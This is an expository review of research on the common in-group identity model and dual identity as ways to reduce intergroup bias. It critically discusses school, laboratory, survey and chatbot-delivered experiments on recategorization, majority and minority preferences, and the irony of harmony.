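In the most recent version, Guerra, Waldzus and colleagues (2021), in *Little "We's*, studied 224 children aged 8 to 10 from eight schools. Each session began with three White children and three Black children, who sat apart and worked on a children's version of the winter survival problem. The White children wore white tags and had the name "Children of Portuguese origin", and the Black children wore brown tags and had the name "Children of African origin". The researchers then brought the six together in one of three ways:

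- In the one-group condition, the children sat in alternate seats around one table. They swapped their tags for a common color, and became "the Portuguese group".
- In the dual-identity condition, the two trios sat at facing tables and worked as one team. They kept their old tags, added a common one, and became "the Portuguese children of Portuguese and African origin".
- In the two-groups condition, the trios kept their names and tags. Each worked on its own second solution and presented it to the other.

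Nobody competed for a prize. This removes one weakness of the 1989 experiment, where the two trios in the two-groups condition were opponents. The conditions still weren't quite equal, because only children in the first two conditions had to produce a joint solution.

White children in both shared-identity conditions said they were keener to play with Black children and invite them home, and less inclined to call them names or hit them, than White children in the two-groups condition. The effects were small. Children in the shared-identity conditions also felt more like a single Portuguese group, and more like a Portuguese group with two parts, but they felt just as much like members of their ethnic group as before.

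Guerra and colleagues mainly wanted to know why a shared identity might work differently for a majority and a minority. They asked the children how they thought the other group saw them, for example as nice or mean. White children who felt that everyone was one group expected Black children to think better of them. Among Black children, those with a dual identity were the ones who expected a better opinion from White children. Guerra and colleagues reason that a dual identity lets Black children believe that White children accept them without asking them to stop being different. Children who expected the other group to think well of them in turn had friendlier intentions toward it.

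The evidence for this account is thin. The one-group and dual-identity conditions produced nearly the same amount of both feelings, so the experiment did not really separate the two. The contrast between White and Black children depends on correlations with how the children happened to feel. Several single links held up, such as the one between expecting a good opinion and having friendlier intentions. But when Guerra and colleagues estimated how the seating and tags affected intended behavior along the whole chain, through these expectations, none of the effects they had predicted was statistically significant. Among the chains involving emotions, only one was significant. It ran through Black children's sense of being one group, and the researchers had not predicted it.

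Earlier experiments had found the opposite. Guerra, Rebelo and colleagues (2010), in *How should intergroup contact be structured to reduce bias*, tested 180 children aged 9 and 10. The one-group condition reduced bias more among Black children, and the dual-identity condition reduced it more among White children. Guerra, Rebelo and colleagues (2013), in *Translating recategorization strategies into an antibias educational intervention*, then turned the procedure into weekly 45-minute sessions for a month, and the one-group version was again more effective for Black children.

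In the 2013 program, the researchers waited a month after the last session before they measured anything. Only recategorization reduced the children's prejudice over time compared with a control condition, so its effect can outlast the sessions, at least when children have had four.

The 2021 article offers several explanations for the reversal. The earlier experiments compared conditions, whereas the later one followed what the children felt. The earlier ones also measured how children rated each other, rather than their emotions and intended behavior. The most interesting explanation is a change in citizenship law. Until 2006, children born in Portugal to immigrants were not Portuguese citizens, and afterwards many more of them were. Black children who are secure in being Portuguese may feel freer to be African as well. Nobody has tested this, but the value of a shared identity plausibly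 depends on whether people's claim to it is secure.

Two other experiments involved no meeting between the groups. In one, *Changing Children's Intergroup Attitudes Toward Refugees*, Cameron, Rutland and colleagues had 253 children aged 5 to 11 read stories in which children from their own group made friends with refugees. One version presented the friends as members of a common group, another gave them a dual identity, and a third treated them as individuals. Children who read the stories had better attitudes toward refugees than a control group did, and the dual-identity version improved them most. Hewstone and Brown would have expected this, since a dual identity reminds the reader that one of the friends is a refugee.

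*Priming group identities affects children's resource distribution among groups* (2024) describes an experiment with 136 Arab Muslim and 136 Jewish children, aged 5 or 10. The children heard about a city whose residents belonged to their own group, the other group or a common one. They then decided whether to release pleasant and unpleasant animals in a city of their own group, a city of the other group or a zoo. Emphasizing a common identity improved attitudes among all the children, while emphasizing one group or the other affected Arab and Jewish children differently. A few sentences about a city were enough to change where the children sent the animals, but the animals were imaginary, so the children had nothing to lose.

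In these school studies, some form of shared identity usually helps. But the results differ on which form helps which children, even across studies by the same team in the same country using much the same procedure.

### Appeals to a nation

A nation is an obvious superordinate group because most people living in it already belong, and a reminder can reach millions of them. In *The ties that bind* (2015), Charnysh, Lucas and Singh reported a survey experiment in India in which Hindus behaved more generously toward Muslims when the researchers made their shared national identity prominent.

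The political scientist Matthew Levendusky applied the model to Democrats and Republicans in *Americans, Not Partisans* (2018). In his experiments, people prompted to think about their American identity came to like the opposing party more. He also used surveys from around July 4 and the 2008 Summer Olympics, and concluded that partisans were less hostile when national feeling was high. Brandt and Turner-Zwinkels (2020) looked for the July 4 effect again and found no additional evidence for it.

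This failure is stronger evidence against an effect of the holiday than against the model. Levendusky decided who would receive the reminder in his experiments, but researchers can't assign people to a date, and July 4 brings a day off and time with family as well as flags. The failure still matters for anyone who hopes that ordinary patriotic events will calm political hostility, because the effect would have to appear without a researcher arranging it.

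### Five rounds with a chatbot

Most appeals of this kind are short texts that are the same for every reader. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026) instead delivered the message through conversations with a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They recruited White Americans through an online research platform, matched to the population on gender, education and politics, and analyzed answers from 658 of them. The other group was immigrants from Latin America, and the chatbot belonged to neither group.

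Every participant first wrote a sentence or two on how people in the United States and immigrants from Latin America could best live together. Five rounds of conversation followed, in which the participant typed at least ten words each time and the chatbot replied with about 150. The researchers assigned people at random to one of four conditions, which differed in the chatbot's hidden instructions:

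- For a common identity, it argued that everyone living in the United States belongs to one group, with the same challenges and the same future, and played down differences.
- For a dual identity, it argued that being American and being Latin American are compatible and equally important.
- For separate identities, it stressed differences in language and values, and the trouble these might cause.
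- In the control condition, it changed the subject to technology in everyday life.

Afterwards, participants rated how far they saw the immigrants as fellow Americans, as both Americans and members of an immigrant group, or as a separate group. They also said whether they thought diversity was good for society, and how likely they were to give immigrants things such as money or food, or to take political action on their behalf, such as signing a petition. They could then leave an email address for up to three organizations that help immigrants.

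The table shows how each condition differed from the control, in standard deviations (d). The article describes a five-point scale for rating group membership but reports an average of 5.23 for one rating, so d is a safer guide than the averages.

| Measure | Common identity | Dual identity | Separate identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees immigrants as a separate group | −0.32 | −0.29 | −0.04 |
| Sees them as both | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
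| Sees them as part of one group | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Believes diversity is good | 0.21 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Willing to give | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Willing to act | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Email sign-ups | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.13 |

Only four of these 21 differences were statistically reliable. The common-identity and dual-identity conversations both made people less likely to see the immigrants as a separate group. The dual-identity conversation also made them more likely to see the immigrants as both a distinct group and part of a shared one, and the common-identity conversation made them somewhat more willing to act.

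The common-identity conversation was meant to make people see one group, but it did not. Jeboda and colleagues suggest that this is too much to expect from a short exchange. The wording of the questions may also have contributed. To score high on the one-group measure, participants had to agree, for example, that they did not see the immigrants as members of specific immigrant groups at all. A person can stop thinking of immigrants as outsiders well before agreeing with that. In the model's terms, the conversations weakened the two-group view but did not replace it with a one-group view.

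The increase in willingness to act was 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. This is weak evidence because the experiment involved nine comparisons across three measures of help, and one reliable result in nine would not be very surprising even if there were no real effect. An overall test across the four conditions found no reliable difference on any of the three measures. Jeboda and colleagues also compared the common-identity and dual-identity conditions combined with the other two combined, and found slightly more willingness to act in the first pair. But they hadn't planned this analysis, and the dual-identity condition alone barely differed from the control.

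The researchers then tested whether the conversations made people more willing to act by changing how they saw the groups. They estimated that seeing immigrants as less separate accounted for 0.055 points of the 0.40-point difference, or about a seventh. So even if the whole difference is real, most of it came about in some other way. This analysis has the same weakness as the mediation analyses in the laboratory experiments, because the researchers changed the conversations but only measured how participants saw the groups.

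The experiment found no effect on behavior, but few people in any condition left an email address for any organization, so it could have missed a modest one. Jeboda and colleagues also cite research by Hackenburg and colleagues in which a chatbot's arguments changed attitudes, but this change did not go with a change in actions such as signing a petition.

### What participants thought they had heard

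A further problem is that most participants in the common-identity condition failed a check on what the chatbot had mostly talked about. The check came after the conversation and offered one answer for each condition, and the researchers had announced in advance that they would exclude anyone who chose wrongly. In the common-identity condition 65.2 percent chose wrongly, compared with 25.4 percent in the dual-identity condition, 8.2 percent in the separate-identities condition and 2 percent in the control condition.

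The chatbot followed its instructions. Two people who didn't know the conditions sorted the conversations into the four types and placed 97.6 percent of the common-identity ones correctly. But 30.4 percent of the participants in that condition thought the chatbot was recommending dual identities. The correct answer described a shared American identity "INSTEAD OF" a focus on cultural differences, and many participants seem not to have noticed the "instead". This fits the ratings, since a message that people hear as "they are American too" probably wouldn't make them forget that there are two groups.

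The original rule would have excluded almost two-thirds of the participants in the common-identity condition. The researchers changed the rule for that condition alone, keeping people who had answered either "common identity" or "dual identity", which reduced the exclusions to 34.8 percent. They reported the change openly and repeated the analysis under the stricter rule, which left only about 71 people in the condition. Most results held, but the link between seeing immigrants as less separate and being willing to act did not. This is a serious loss because that link was the article's main evidence that recategorization leads people to help.

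More seriously, both rules undermine random assignment, which makes the conditions comparable only if the researchers keep the people they assigned. Here they removed about a third of one condition and almost nobody from the control, based on a question people answered after the conversation. Those who could recall an argument for a shared American identity may have been more attentive, or more sympathetic to it from the start, so some of the differences in the table could reflect who stayed in the analysis. Analyzing everyone who finished a conversation, whatever they remembered, would avoid this and would probably show smaller effects.

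The separate-identities conversation did not make people see the immigrants as more separate than the control group did. Jeboda and colleagues conclude that a single conversation is better at weakening a boundary between groups than at creating one. But their analysis of the transcripts suggests another explanation. Talk of a shared American identity was about as common in the separate-identities conversations as in the common-identity ones, so participants may never have received a purely divisive message. A chatbot that delivered only a divisive message might do more harm.

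Most participants also brought up whether immigrants were in the country legally, often in the first round. The chatbot's argument did not distinguish between legal and illegal immigrants. For a participant who thinks that only legal residents can belong, "American" excludes some of the immigrants under discussion, much as "football fan" excluded people who weren't fans at Lancaster.

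## Laboratory experiments that keep the original groups visible

The trios in the survival experiments lost almost nothing when they merged, but members of real groups may lose something they care about. In several experiments, a shared label increased their bias.

Distinctiveness threat would explain this. A label that covers both groups makes the difference between them less visible. People who mind can restore that difference by rating their own group further above the other, even if they had no prior dislike of it, so an attempt to reduce bias can increase it. Brewer argued in 1991 that people need both to belong and to stand apart, and a very inclusive group meets only the first need. A merger can also threaten people through loss of status and uncertainty about what a typical member is like, according to *An application of the dual identity model and active categorization* (Prasch,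 Neelim and colleagues, 2022).

### When the university alone came to mind

Hornsey and Hogg (2000), in *Subgroup Relations*, studied humanities students and math and science students at the University of Queensland in Australia. In the first experiment, 178 students worked on a decision-making task without contact with the other group. The researchers separately varied the prominence of the students' university and of their field of study, so some students had both in mind, some had only one and some had neither.

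Bias was strongest when only the university identity was prominent and weakest when both identities were. A second experiment with 135 students produced the same pattern.

This contradicts the simplest form of the model. In a handbook chapter, Brewer and Gaertner say its premise is that people become less biased when the line between in-group and out-group is less prominent. On that premise, students who thought only about their university should have shown the least bias, but they showed the most.

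Reminding students of their university was associated with less bias when they already had their fields in mind, and with more bias when they did not. A theory in which shared labels always reduce bias, or always increase it, can't explain both results. They make sense if the shared label brings some warmth and some threat, and if people feel less threatened when their original group stays in view.

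Gaertner and Dovidio could reply that reminding students of their shared university doesn't necessarily make them feel like one group. A humanities student who hears about "University of Queensland students" may immediately think about how she differs from the engineers. If so, the experiment doesn't test what happens when people see themselves as one group. The 1989 experiment used much more than a reminder to make students feel that way. This is a fair defense of the theory, but it doesn't help much in practice, because a reminder is often all that anyone can offer to groups of thousands.

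If distinctiveness threat is the cause, the reaction should be worst when the two sides seem most alike. Hornsey and Hogg (2000), in *Intergroup similarity and subgroup relations*, tested this with 82 students by varying how similar the two fields appeared. Students who had only the university in mind discriminated more against the other side when it seemed similar to their own. Among students who had both identities in mind, there was only a trend toward treating a similar group better. A second study, with 265 students, measured how similar they already thought the fields were and found a comparable pattern. People who are told how much they have in common may therefore react by looking for differences, although Gaertner and Dovidio list similarity among the conditions that can bring groups together.

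In the second experiment in *Subgroup Relations*, members of subgroups that lay wholly inside the superordinate group were more sensitive to how the researchers portrayed that group than members of subgroups that extended beyond it. A university department, for example, exists only within its university, whereas a religious group on campus has members elsewhere and may have less to fear from how the university is portrayed.

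### Who reacts against a shared label

*Recategorization and subgroup identification* (Crisp, Stone and Hall, 2006) reports three experiments in which recategorization increased bias only among people who identified strongly with their original group. The increase appeared both on direct questions and on implicit measures, which try to detect attitudes without asking about them. This makes it less likely that strong identifiers were just using the questionnaire to protest against being recategorized.

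In a fourth experiment, which again used a university and its faculties, Crisp and colleagues kept the original groups prominent inside the larger one. People who identified strongly with their original group no longer became more biased, and overall bias was lowest in this condition. The average reaction to a shared label can therefore be misleading, because it depends on how many strong identifiers are in the sample.

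Stone and Crisp (2007), in *Superordinate and Subgroup Identification as Predictors of Intergroup Evaluation*, also measured attachment to the larger group. In their first study, 85 British students reported how strongly they identified as British and as European. They then read about Britain merging into a "United States of Europe", including the argument that British people should give up "outdated notions of their special status". Finally, they rated how they would feel about working in a mainly British or a mainly French team, and how much they would want its leader to be British or French.

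The table shows standardized coefficients from this study. A coefficient of 0.43 means that a student one standard deviation higher in identification was 0.43 standard deviations higher on the outcome, with the other kind of identification held constant.

| | Rating of the British | Rating of the French | Bias toward the British |
|---|---|---|---|
| British identification | 0.49 | −0.04 | 0.43 |
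| European identification | −0.08 | 0.49 | −0.39 |

Students who felt more British thought better of a British team but no worse of a French one, as Brewer's account of in-group favoritism predicts. Feeling more European went with a better opinion of a French team and no worse an opinion of a British one, as Gaertner and Dovidio expect of recategorization. The two kinds of identification did not interact, so a student who felt both strongly British and strongly European would think better of both teams.

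Everyone in this study read the passage about Europe, so it can't show whether the passage made anyone more biased. Later studies in the same article compared bias when the researchers had and hadn't made Europe prominent. Stronger European identification went with lower bias only when they had, but stronger British identification went with higher bias in both cases. Part of the apparent backlash among people who identified strongly as British may therefore be bias they already had. The experiments by Crisp and colleagues are better evidence of a backlash because they found an increase in bias.

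The passage is also insulting enough that a proud Briton might object just to its tone. Stone and Crisp acknowledge this, but report that in the 2006 experiments a shared label alone had the same effects as the longer passage.

Strong attachment to the original groups can make a shared label ineffective without causing a backlash. Crisp, Walsh and Hewstone (2006), in *Crossed categorization in common ingroup contexts*, studied how participants rated people who shared one membership with them but not another. Imposing a common group changed these ratings when the original memberships were unimportant. When they were important, participants rated others by how many memberships they shared, much as they did without a common group.

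### Equal groups with different strengths

Hewstone and Brown advised letting each group be good at something different. Dovidio, Gaertner and Validzic (1998) tested this advice in *Intergroup Bias* with two groups of three, who first worked separately. Before the groups met, the researchers told them either that they had performed equally well or that one had done better. They also told the groups that their tasks had been either of the same kind or of different kinds.

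Bias disappeared in only one of the four combinations, when the groups had equal status and different areas of expertise. Groups that do equally well on the same task have nothing to distinguish them, and groups with different tasks but unequal results can still argue about which is better. With equal status and separate strengths, each group can be proud of something without belittling the other.

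Hewstone and Brown had predicted this outcome, but Dovidio and colleagues also asked participants how they saw the groups. A more inclusive view of the groups accounted statistically for the fall in bias, consistent with the common in-group identity model, although a mediation analysis alone can't show that this view caused the fall. Groups with clearly different roles still ended up seeing themselves as more united, perhaps because people accept a common identity more easily when they aren't worried about losing their original one.

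### Dual identity and the risk of explaining everything

Gaertner and Dovidio responded to the problem of threat by treating dual identity as a second form of recategorization. The idea predates Hornsey and Hogg's results. The 1989 article had already suggested keeping both levels in mind, and the diagram in *Reducing Prejudice* (1999) includes "two subgroups in one group", but Gaertner and Dovidio came to rely on dual identity more over time. Dovidio, Gaertner and Kafati (2000), in *Group identity and intergroup relations*, argued that it could bring the benefits of a strong common identity without requiring people to give up ethnic and racial identities they value. In a later chapter, Dovidio and colleagues cited Hornsey and Hogg's results in explaining why the model needs a dual identity.

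Adding dual identity makes the model more realistic but also harder to refute. Researchers can attribute a fall in bias to a one-group representation if people stop noticing the original groups, to a dual identity if the groups remain obvious, or to decategorization if people start to see one another as individuals. Only the two-group representation predicts that bias will persist, and when it does, researchers can always say that participants must still have been seeing two groups.

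The Colgate University experiments show the difficulty. White students watched a video interview that ended with a Black student describing himself in one of the four ways that illustrated the model's representations. In one experiment, the researchers measured prejudice toward Black people in general and the hours that participants volunteered to help a Black student organization. Another experiment left out the "unique individual" description. In that one, the student had fallen behind in his work because of illness, and participants could put up posters for him.

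| How he described himself | Prejudice | Hours volunteered | Posters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Colgate student | 1.68 | 0.85 | 2.73 |
| A Black Colgate student | 2.47 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| A Black person | 2.24 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| A unique individual | 2.32 | 0.55 | – |

The dual identity did no better than the purely racial one. A student who called himself a Black Colgate student got about a sixth as many posters as one who mentioned only the college. This is nearly the reverse of what Hornsey and Hogg found, but their Queensland students were thinking about their own two identities, while the Colgate students were reacting to someone else's.

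Dovidio and colleagues had expected Whites to respond badly, because majority groups tend to prefer a single common identity. They explained the different pattern in the earlier Portuguese experiments by pointing to Portugal's more recent history of African immigration. *Social Identities and Social Context* (Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues, 2005) describes developments in the model, including the ideas that an identity can mean different things to different groups and that its effects depend on context and values. Each explanation is plausible, but together they allow the model to fit almost any result, unless researchers say beforehand which form of shared identity should work for whom.

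With all these additions, the model still claims that bias falls because people come to feel that they share a membership with the other group. The clearest evidence against this claim would be an experiment that reliably strengthened that feeling, in either form, but left bias unchanged. It would also count against the model if cooperating groups lost their bias without feeling any common membership, since Hewstone and Brown's proposal would then be enough to explain the result. A failure to replicate the difference between strong and weak identifiers would undermine distinctiveness threat as the reason merging sometimes backfires, but the rest of the model could survive.

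A dual identity may also have a drawback that none of these experiments measured. In research on in-group projection, people with dual identities were the most inclined to treat their own group as the model for the shared group.

### People who belong to both groups

Levy, Galinsky and colleagues (2023), in *Ingroup love, outgroup hate, and the gateway group effect*, studied how people react to someone else's dual identity. To a non-Muslim American, a Muslim American belongs to both an in-group and an out-group. Observers might average the two memberships, or they might judge by the out-group membership alone, as White observers often do when they classify someone with one Black and one White parent as Black. Levy and colleagues predicted instead that the shared membership would matter most, because bias consists largely of favoritism toward the in-group.

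Levy and colleagues ran three studies, one correlational and two experimental, that measured or varied how strongly Americans thought Muslim Americans or Mexican Americans identified with each of their two groups. Describing a group as strongly attached to both identities improved attitudes toward that group and toward the out-group it was connected to, such as Muslims outside the United States. The researchers call this the gateway-group effect. It is relevant to Hewstone and Brown's worry about generalization because goodwill seems to have spread to people who had no American identity.

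The comparison somewhat favors dual identity. In the second study, participants heard that Muslim Americans identified mainly with Americans, mainly with Muslims, or with both groups. If participants who heard "both" were friendlier than those who heard "mainly with Muslims", the first description may have improved attitudes, or the second may have worsened them.

It is also unclear why Muslim Americans gained from a dual identity when the Black student at Colgate did not. People may look for evidence of loyalty. The groups in these studies were explicitly committed to being American, whereas the label "a Black Colgate student" gives little indication of how much the college matters to him. An earlier article, *Bridges or Barriers?* (Levy, Saguy and colleagues, 2017), warned that groups with two identities can make relations worse if either side suspects them of divided loyalties. Testing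 this condition directly would be useful because the two lines of research, both with Dovidio as an author, suggest opposite conclusions.

### Who looks like a leader

Gündemir, Homan and colleagues (2014), in *Think Leader, Think White?*, applied dual identity to hiring and promotion in the Netherlands. They used the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can with two keys. If someone is faster when Dutch names share a key with words such as "boss" than when Arab-Dutch names do, they infer that the person associates leadership more with the native Dutch. In the first of four studies, 40 students, 13 of them from ethnic minorities, showed this tendency on average, scoring half a standard deviation above zero, where zero means no difference.

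In the fourth study, a prominent dual identity weakened the association, which could in turn reduce favoritism toward White candidates in hypothetical promotion decisions. The result is promising, but the sample was small. The study began with 70 people, but Gündemir and colleagues analyzed only native-Dutch participants and excluded several for reasons that included mistakes with the T-shirts used in the procedure.

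Their explanation is also puzzling. They argue that people classify a minority candidate by ethnicity first and so fail to see the candidate as a leader. But a dual identity keeps ethnicity in view, so by this reasoning a single common identity should work at least as well. They preferred a dual identity partly because a dominant group may claim the common identity for itself.

### When people can move between groups

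*Dual Identity and Prejudice* (Shi, Dang and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to a test that could count against the model. It studied how urban residents in China view migrants from the countryside. China registers households as urban or rural, and rural registration excludes migrants from many services that urban residents receive.

In the first study, 71 urban residents each read one of two short articles online. The dual-identity article said that residents and migrants have different traditions but are all Chinese, and the other was about a museum exhibition. Prejudice, measured on a seven-point scale by how much distance people wanted to keep from migrants, averaged 2.58 after the dual-identity article and 2.95 after the other, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

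The second study, with 132 residents, added a news story about whether a reform had let migrants get urban registration. Shi and colleagues predicted that a dual identity would help only if residents read that migrants could now get it. Residents who think migrants can join their group should worry more about keeping the group distinct, and a dual identity should ease that worry.

| News about the reform | Prejudice after the dual-identity article | Prejudice after the museum article |
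|---|---|---|
| Migrants can get urban registration | 2.41 | 3.03 |
| Migrants still cannot | 2.56 | 2.50 |

The prediction held, and the difference between the two rows was statistically reliable (p = 0.027). The researchers also asked whether residents and migrants both contribute to making China a better nation. The dual-identity article raised agreement by about the same amount whichever news story people had read, but it reduced prejudice only among residents who had read that migrants could join them. Taken at face value, the other residents felt a stronger sense of shared membership without becoming less biased. The article therefore seems to have canceled the extra prejudice that appeared after the news about migrants joining, rather than making people warmer toward migrants in general. This is the pattern we would expect if distinctiveness threat caused that extra prejudice.

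The study has several limitations. The question about contributing to the nation is a poor measure of dual identity, because someone could agree with it without feeling any bond with migrants. Shi and colleagues also inferred the threat rather than measuring it. The news story changed beliefs only slightly. Those who read that the reform had succeeded rated the chances of becoming an urban resident at 2.26 out of 7, compared with 1.85 among the others. No version of the article described everyone simply as Chinese, so the study can't show that keeping the two groups visible was what helped.

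## Surveys and experiments on groups unequal in size or power

The urban residents in Shi and colleagues' experiments had far more rights than the rural migrants they rated, and the researchers did not ask the migrants for their views. In the laboratory trios, the two groups were the same size, and usually neither had power over the other. Most groups outside the laboratory are unequal, and the stronger and weaker groups may want different things from a shared identity.

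### A school, merged banks and stepfamilies

Gaertner and Dovidio used surveys to see whether the model fit groups that already lived, studied or worked together. They started from the contact hypothesis, which holds that meeting members of another group reduces prejudice under the right conditions. In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport listed four such conditions: equal status when the groups meet, cooperation, common goals and the support of authorities or custom. Dovidio, Gaertner and Kawakami (2003) point out in *Intergroup Contact* that Allport also thought people of different ethnic groups who work side by side gain more if they see themselves as a team. The surveys tested whether this sense of being a team explains why Allport's conditions reduce prejudice.

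In 1994 Gaertner, Rust and colleagues reported a survey of 1,357 students at a multiethnic high school in the United States. The students rated conditions at the school, such as how equal the ethnic groups were and how much they cooperated. They also rated how much the student body felt like one group, separate groups, individuals, or different groups playing on the same team. The last rating measured dual identity. The researchers calculated bias by comparing students' feelings toward their own ethnic group with their feelings toward the others.

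Gaertner and his colleagues also surveyed 229 executives of banks that had merged, and college students from stepfamilies. In all three settings, people who reported better contact felt more like one group, and people who felt this way reported better relations. Dovidio and Gaertner conclude that good contact reduces bias partly by changing how people see the groups. Contact may also reduce bias in other ways, such as through friendship.

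*Relative Importance of Contact Conditions in Explaining Prejudice Reduction* compares the contact conditions with one another, using three cohorts of high school students and a sample from a middle school. The chance to get to know people from other groups and the need to rely on them were the most consistent predictors of a common identity and the best predictors of lower prejudice.

The results for dual identity conflicted. At the high school, students who described themselves as both American and members of their ethnic group showed less bias than those who named only their ethnic group. The bank executives who saw the merged bank as two groups within one showed more bias.

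Gaertner and Dovidio explain this by each organization's purpose. A school can do its job while students still think of themselves as Korean or Black, but a merger is supposed to replace two companies with one. An executive who still notices the two old banks may take this as a sign that the merger is going badly. The explanation is sensible, but they offered it after seeing the results. Researchers could test it better by predicting the difference beforehand, then comparing mergers that aim to absorb one company with mergers that let both keep their names and habits.

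Two experiments with artificial groups suggest that the purpose of a merger isn't the whole explanation. *Continuing and Changing Group Identities (2003)* reports that when people felt their old group continued inside the merged one, those attached to the old group became more attached to the new one, but also showed more bias toward the other half of the merger. Because these groups had no business purpose, participants couldn't have seen the survival of the old groups as a business failure.

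The contradiction may also come partly from what dual identity was compared with in each survey. Students with a dual identity looked good next to students who gave no sign of a shared identity. An executive who doesn't see "two groups within one" may see two separate banks, but may also see a single bank with no internal boundary, and a dual identity could easily look bad next to that. If so, the two surveys agree more than they seem to, because dual identity would fall between separate groups and one group in both.

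All three surveys were cross-sectional: each person answered everything at about the same time. The researchers did not control even the quality of the contact, so the doubts about cause that weaken the laboratory mediation analyses apply to every link here. A student who already likes other ethnic groups will probably seek them out, find the school cooperative and feel that everyone belongs together. Someone who is happy at school, or whose job survived the merger, may give positive answers to every question.

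*Social Harmony versus Social Change* (Dovidio, 2010), a lecture at the University of Western Ontario, included a study by West, Pearson and colleagues that tracked friendship between college roommates every two weeks. In pairs from different ethnic groups, friendship held up better when a student saw more in common among the new students as a whole. Because the sense of commonality came before the change in friendship, that change could not have produced it, though a sociable temperament might still explain both.

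### What majorities and minorities prefer

Even if a shared identity reduces bias, the two groups have to agree on what kind they want. In 2003, Dovidio and Kafati asked White and Black respondents to rate four ways for groups to live together. Dovidio matches each of the four to one of the model's representations.

| Arrangement | Representation in the model | White respondents | Black respondents |
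|---|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | One group | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Multiculturalism | Dual identity | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Individualism | Separate individuals | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Separatism | Two groups | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Black respondents rated multiculturalism 2.1 points above anything else, while White respondents gave their highest rating to individualism, in which nobody belongs to a group at all. Writers often summarize these results as Blacks wanting a dual identity and Whites wanting one group, which is right only about the Black respondents. Race stops mattering under both assimilation and individualism, and Dovidio and colleagues describe both as forms of colorblindness.

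White respondents were also less opposed to multiculturalism than the usual summary suggests. They rated it only 0.6 points below assimilation, whereas Black respondents rated assimilation 2.8 points below multiculturalism. If the aim is an arrangement that neither group dislikes much, multiculturalism is the best choice, because the lower of its two group ratings (4.7) is higher than that of any other arrangement.

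Dovidio and colleagues report that other researchers have found the same broad division between majorities and minorities in several countries. *Commonality and the Complexity of "We"* (Dovidio, Gaertner and Saguy, 2009) attributes it to the groups' different interests. Members of a majority want to preserve a system that benefits them, and a one-group view draws attention away from who benefits. Members of a minority want to raise their group's status, which is hard to do if nobody mentions the group.

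Wright, Brody and Aron (2004), in *Intergroup Contact*, suggest that lower-status groups may also object to a shared identity because they suspect it will mostly reflect the higher-status group. For a Black student, being "just a Colgate student" may mean acting like the White students who make up most of the college. This concern is close to the in-group projection critique.

The comparison of Black and White Americans can't show whether size or power produces these preferences, since White Americans have been both more numerous and more powerful. Saguy, Dovidio and Pratto separated the two in 2008 by creating groups in the laboratory and giving one control over resources. Members of the more powerful group preferred to talk about what the groups had in common, while those with less power were keener to talk about the differences as well. So a few minutes of power are enough to produce something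 like the preferences of a real majority, even when the groups have no history.

Gaertner and Dovidio have proposed that different forms of shared identity may suit different groups. Wright and colleagues see a practical problem with this, because the two sides meet together, and an organizer can hardly get the minority members to keep their group in mind while the majority members forget about it. Wright and colleagues suggest using the approaches in sequence over several meetings instead. That might work in a school or a company, where people meet repeatedly.

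Mismatched preferences may themselves harm relations between groups. Dovidio and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Piontkowski, Rohmann and Florack in which groups felt more threatened by each other when they disagreed about how much a minority should adapt. A majority can see a minority's dual identity as a challenge to the dominant culture, while a minority can see the majority's one-group view as a denial that its own traditions have any value. Each side may therefore offend the other with a proposal it considers friendly.

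### The Black student on the videotape

Dovidio, Gaertner and Johnson tested one side of this problem in 1999, in the first of the Colgate University experiments. White students responded best when a Black student on video called himself only a Colgate student, and presenting a dual identity did not improve their response. They expected to meet him later, but he was an actor working for the researchers, who had tested the script beforehand to make sure he came across well.

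The second experiment, in which he needed help with posters, also measured feelings toward the man himself.

| How he described himself | Attitude toward him | Empathic concern |
|---|---|---|
| A Colgate student | 5.00 | 3.35 |
| A Black Colgate student | 4.55 | 2.47 |
| A Black person | 4.33 | 2.58 |

The overall differences in attitude could have been chance (p = 0.08), but those in empathic concern were statistically significant (p = 0.04). This helps to explain why students agreed to put up so few posters for the Black Colgate student. Many may have liked him about as well but felt less sorry for him. When Dovidio and colleagues controlled for empathic concern, the coefficient linking his self-description to help fell by only about a quarter, from 0.46 to 0.35, so his words must have affected help mostly in some other way.

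The White students may have disliked hearing an identity that didn't match their own preference for one group, or they may have taken "a Black Colgate student" as a sign that the Black student didn't much want their company. To tell these apart, researchers would need to test how Black students react to White students who describe themselves in the same ways. Dovidio and colleagues didn't do this, because someone who says "I see myself primarily as a White person" sounds like a white supremacist. They acknowledge that their experiments therefore can't show which explanation is right.

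Black respondents tend to want a dual identity, according to Dovidio and Kafati's ratings, yet the Black student received more help when he didn't mention one. He would do best in the short run by leaving out his race. Whether that would also be best for Black students as a group depends on what happens to inequality when nobody talks about it.

### The irony of harmony

Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009), in *The Irony of Harmony*, tested whether friendly contact can mislead the weaker side. They randomly assigned students to two groups of three and put one group in charge of dividing ten course credits between the groups. Before the division, the six students met and discussed either what the groups had in common or how they differed.

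Talking about common ground improved the two groups' feelings toward each other. It also led the students without power to expect the other group to divide the credits more fairly. But the students in charge gave the weaker group less than an equal share whichever topic they had discussed, according to Medical Xpress' *The irony of harmony* (2009). The students without power who had talked about differences expected less, so their expectations were more accurate.

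Dovidio gives coefficients that show why the weaker group's expectations rose. Talk of common ground, compared with talk of differences, improved its attitude toward the other group by 0.76, and each point of attitude went with 0.67 more expectation of good treatment. The same talk reduced its attention to inequality by 0.87, and each point of attention went with 0.21 less expectation. These are two middle steps of the kind found in the earlier mediation analyses, so their effects add up:

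rise in expectations = (0.76 × 0.67) + (−0.87 × −0.21) − 0.01 = 0.68

Neither step explains the final 0.01, and the total matches the reported 0.67 apart from rounding. About three-quarters of the rise went through liking the other group, and about a quarter through paying less attention to who held the credits. As with mediation analyses generally, this split does not prove that either step caused the rise.

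Judging a program by ratings alone can be misleading. After the common-ground sessions, the students in charge felt warmer toward the other group but did not give it more credits. A questionnaire would have made the sessions look like a success for both sides. The reciprocity account explains this result fairly well. Much like the giver in a dictator game, the students in charge would receive nothing from the other group afterwards, so they had no practical reason to act on their warmer feelings when allocating credits.

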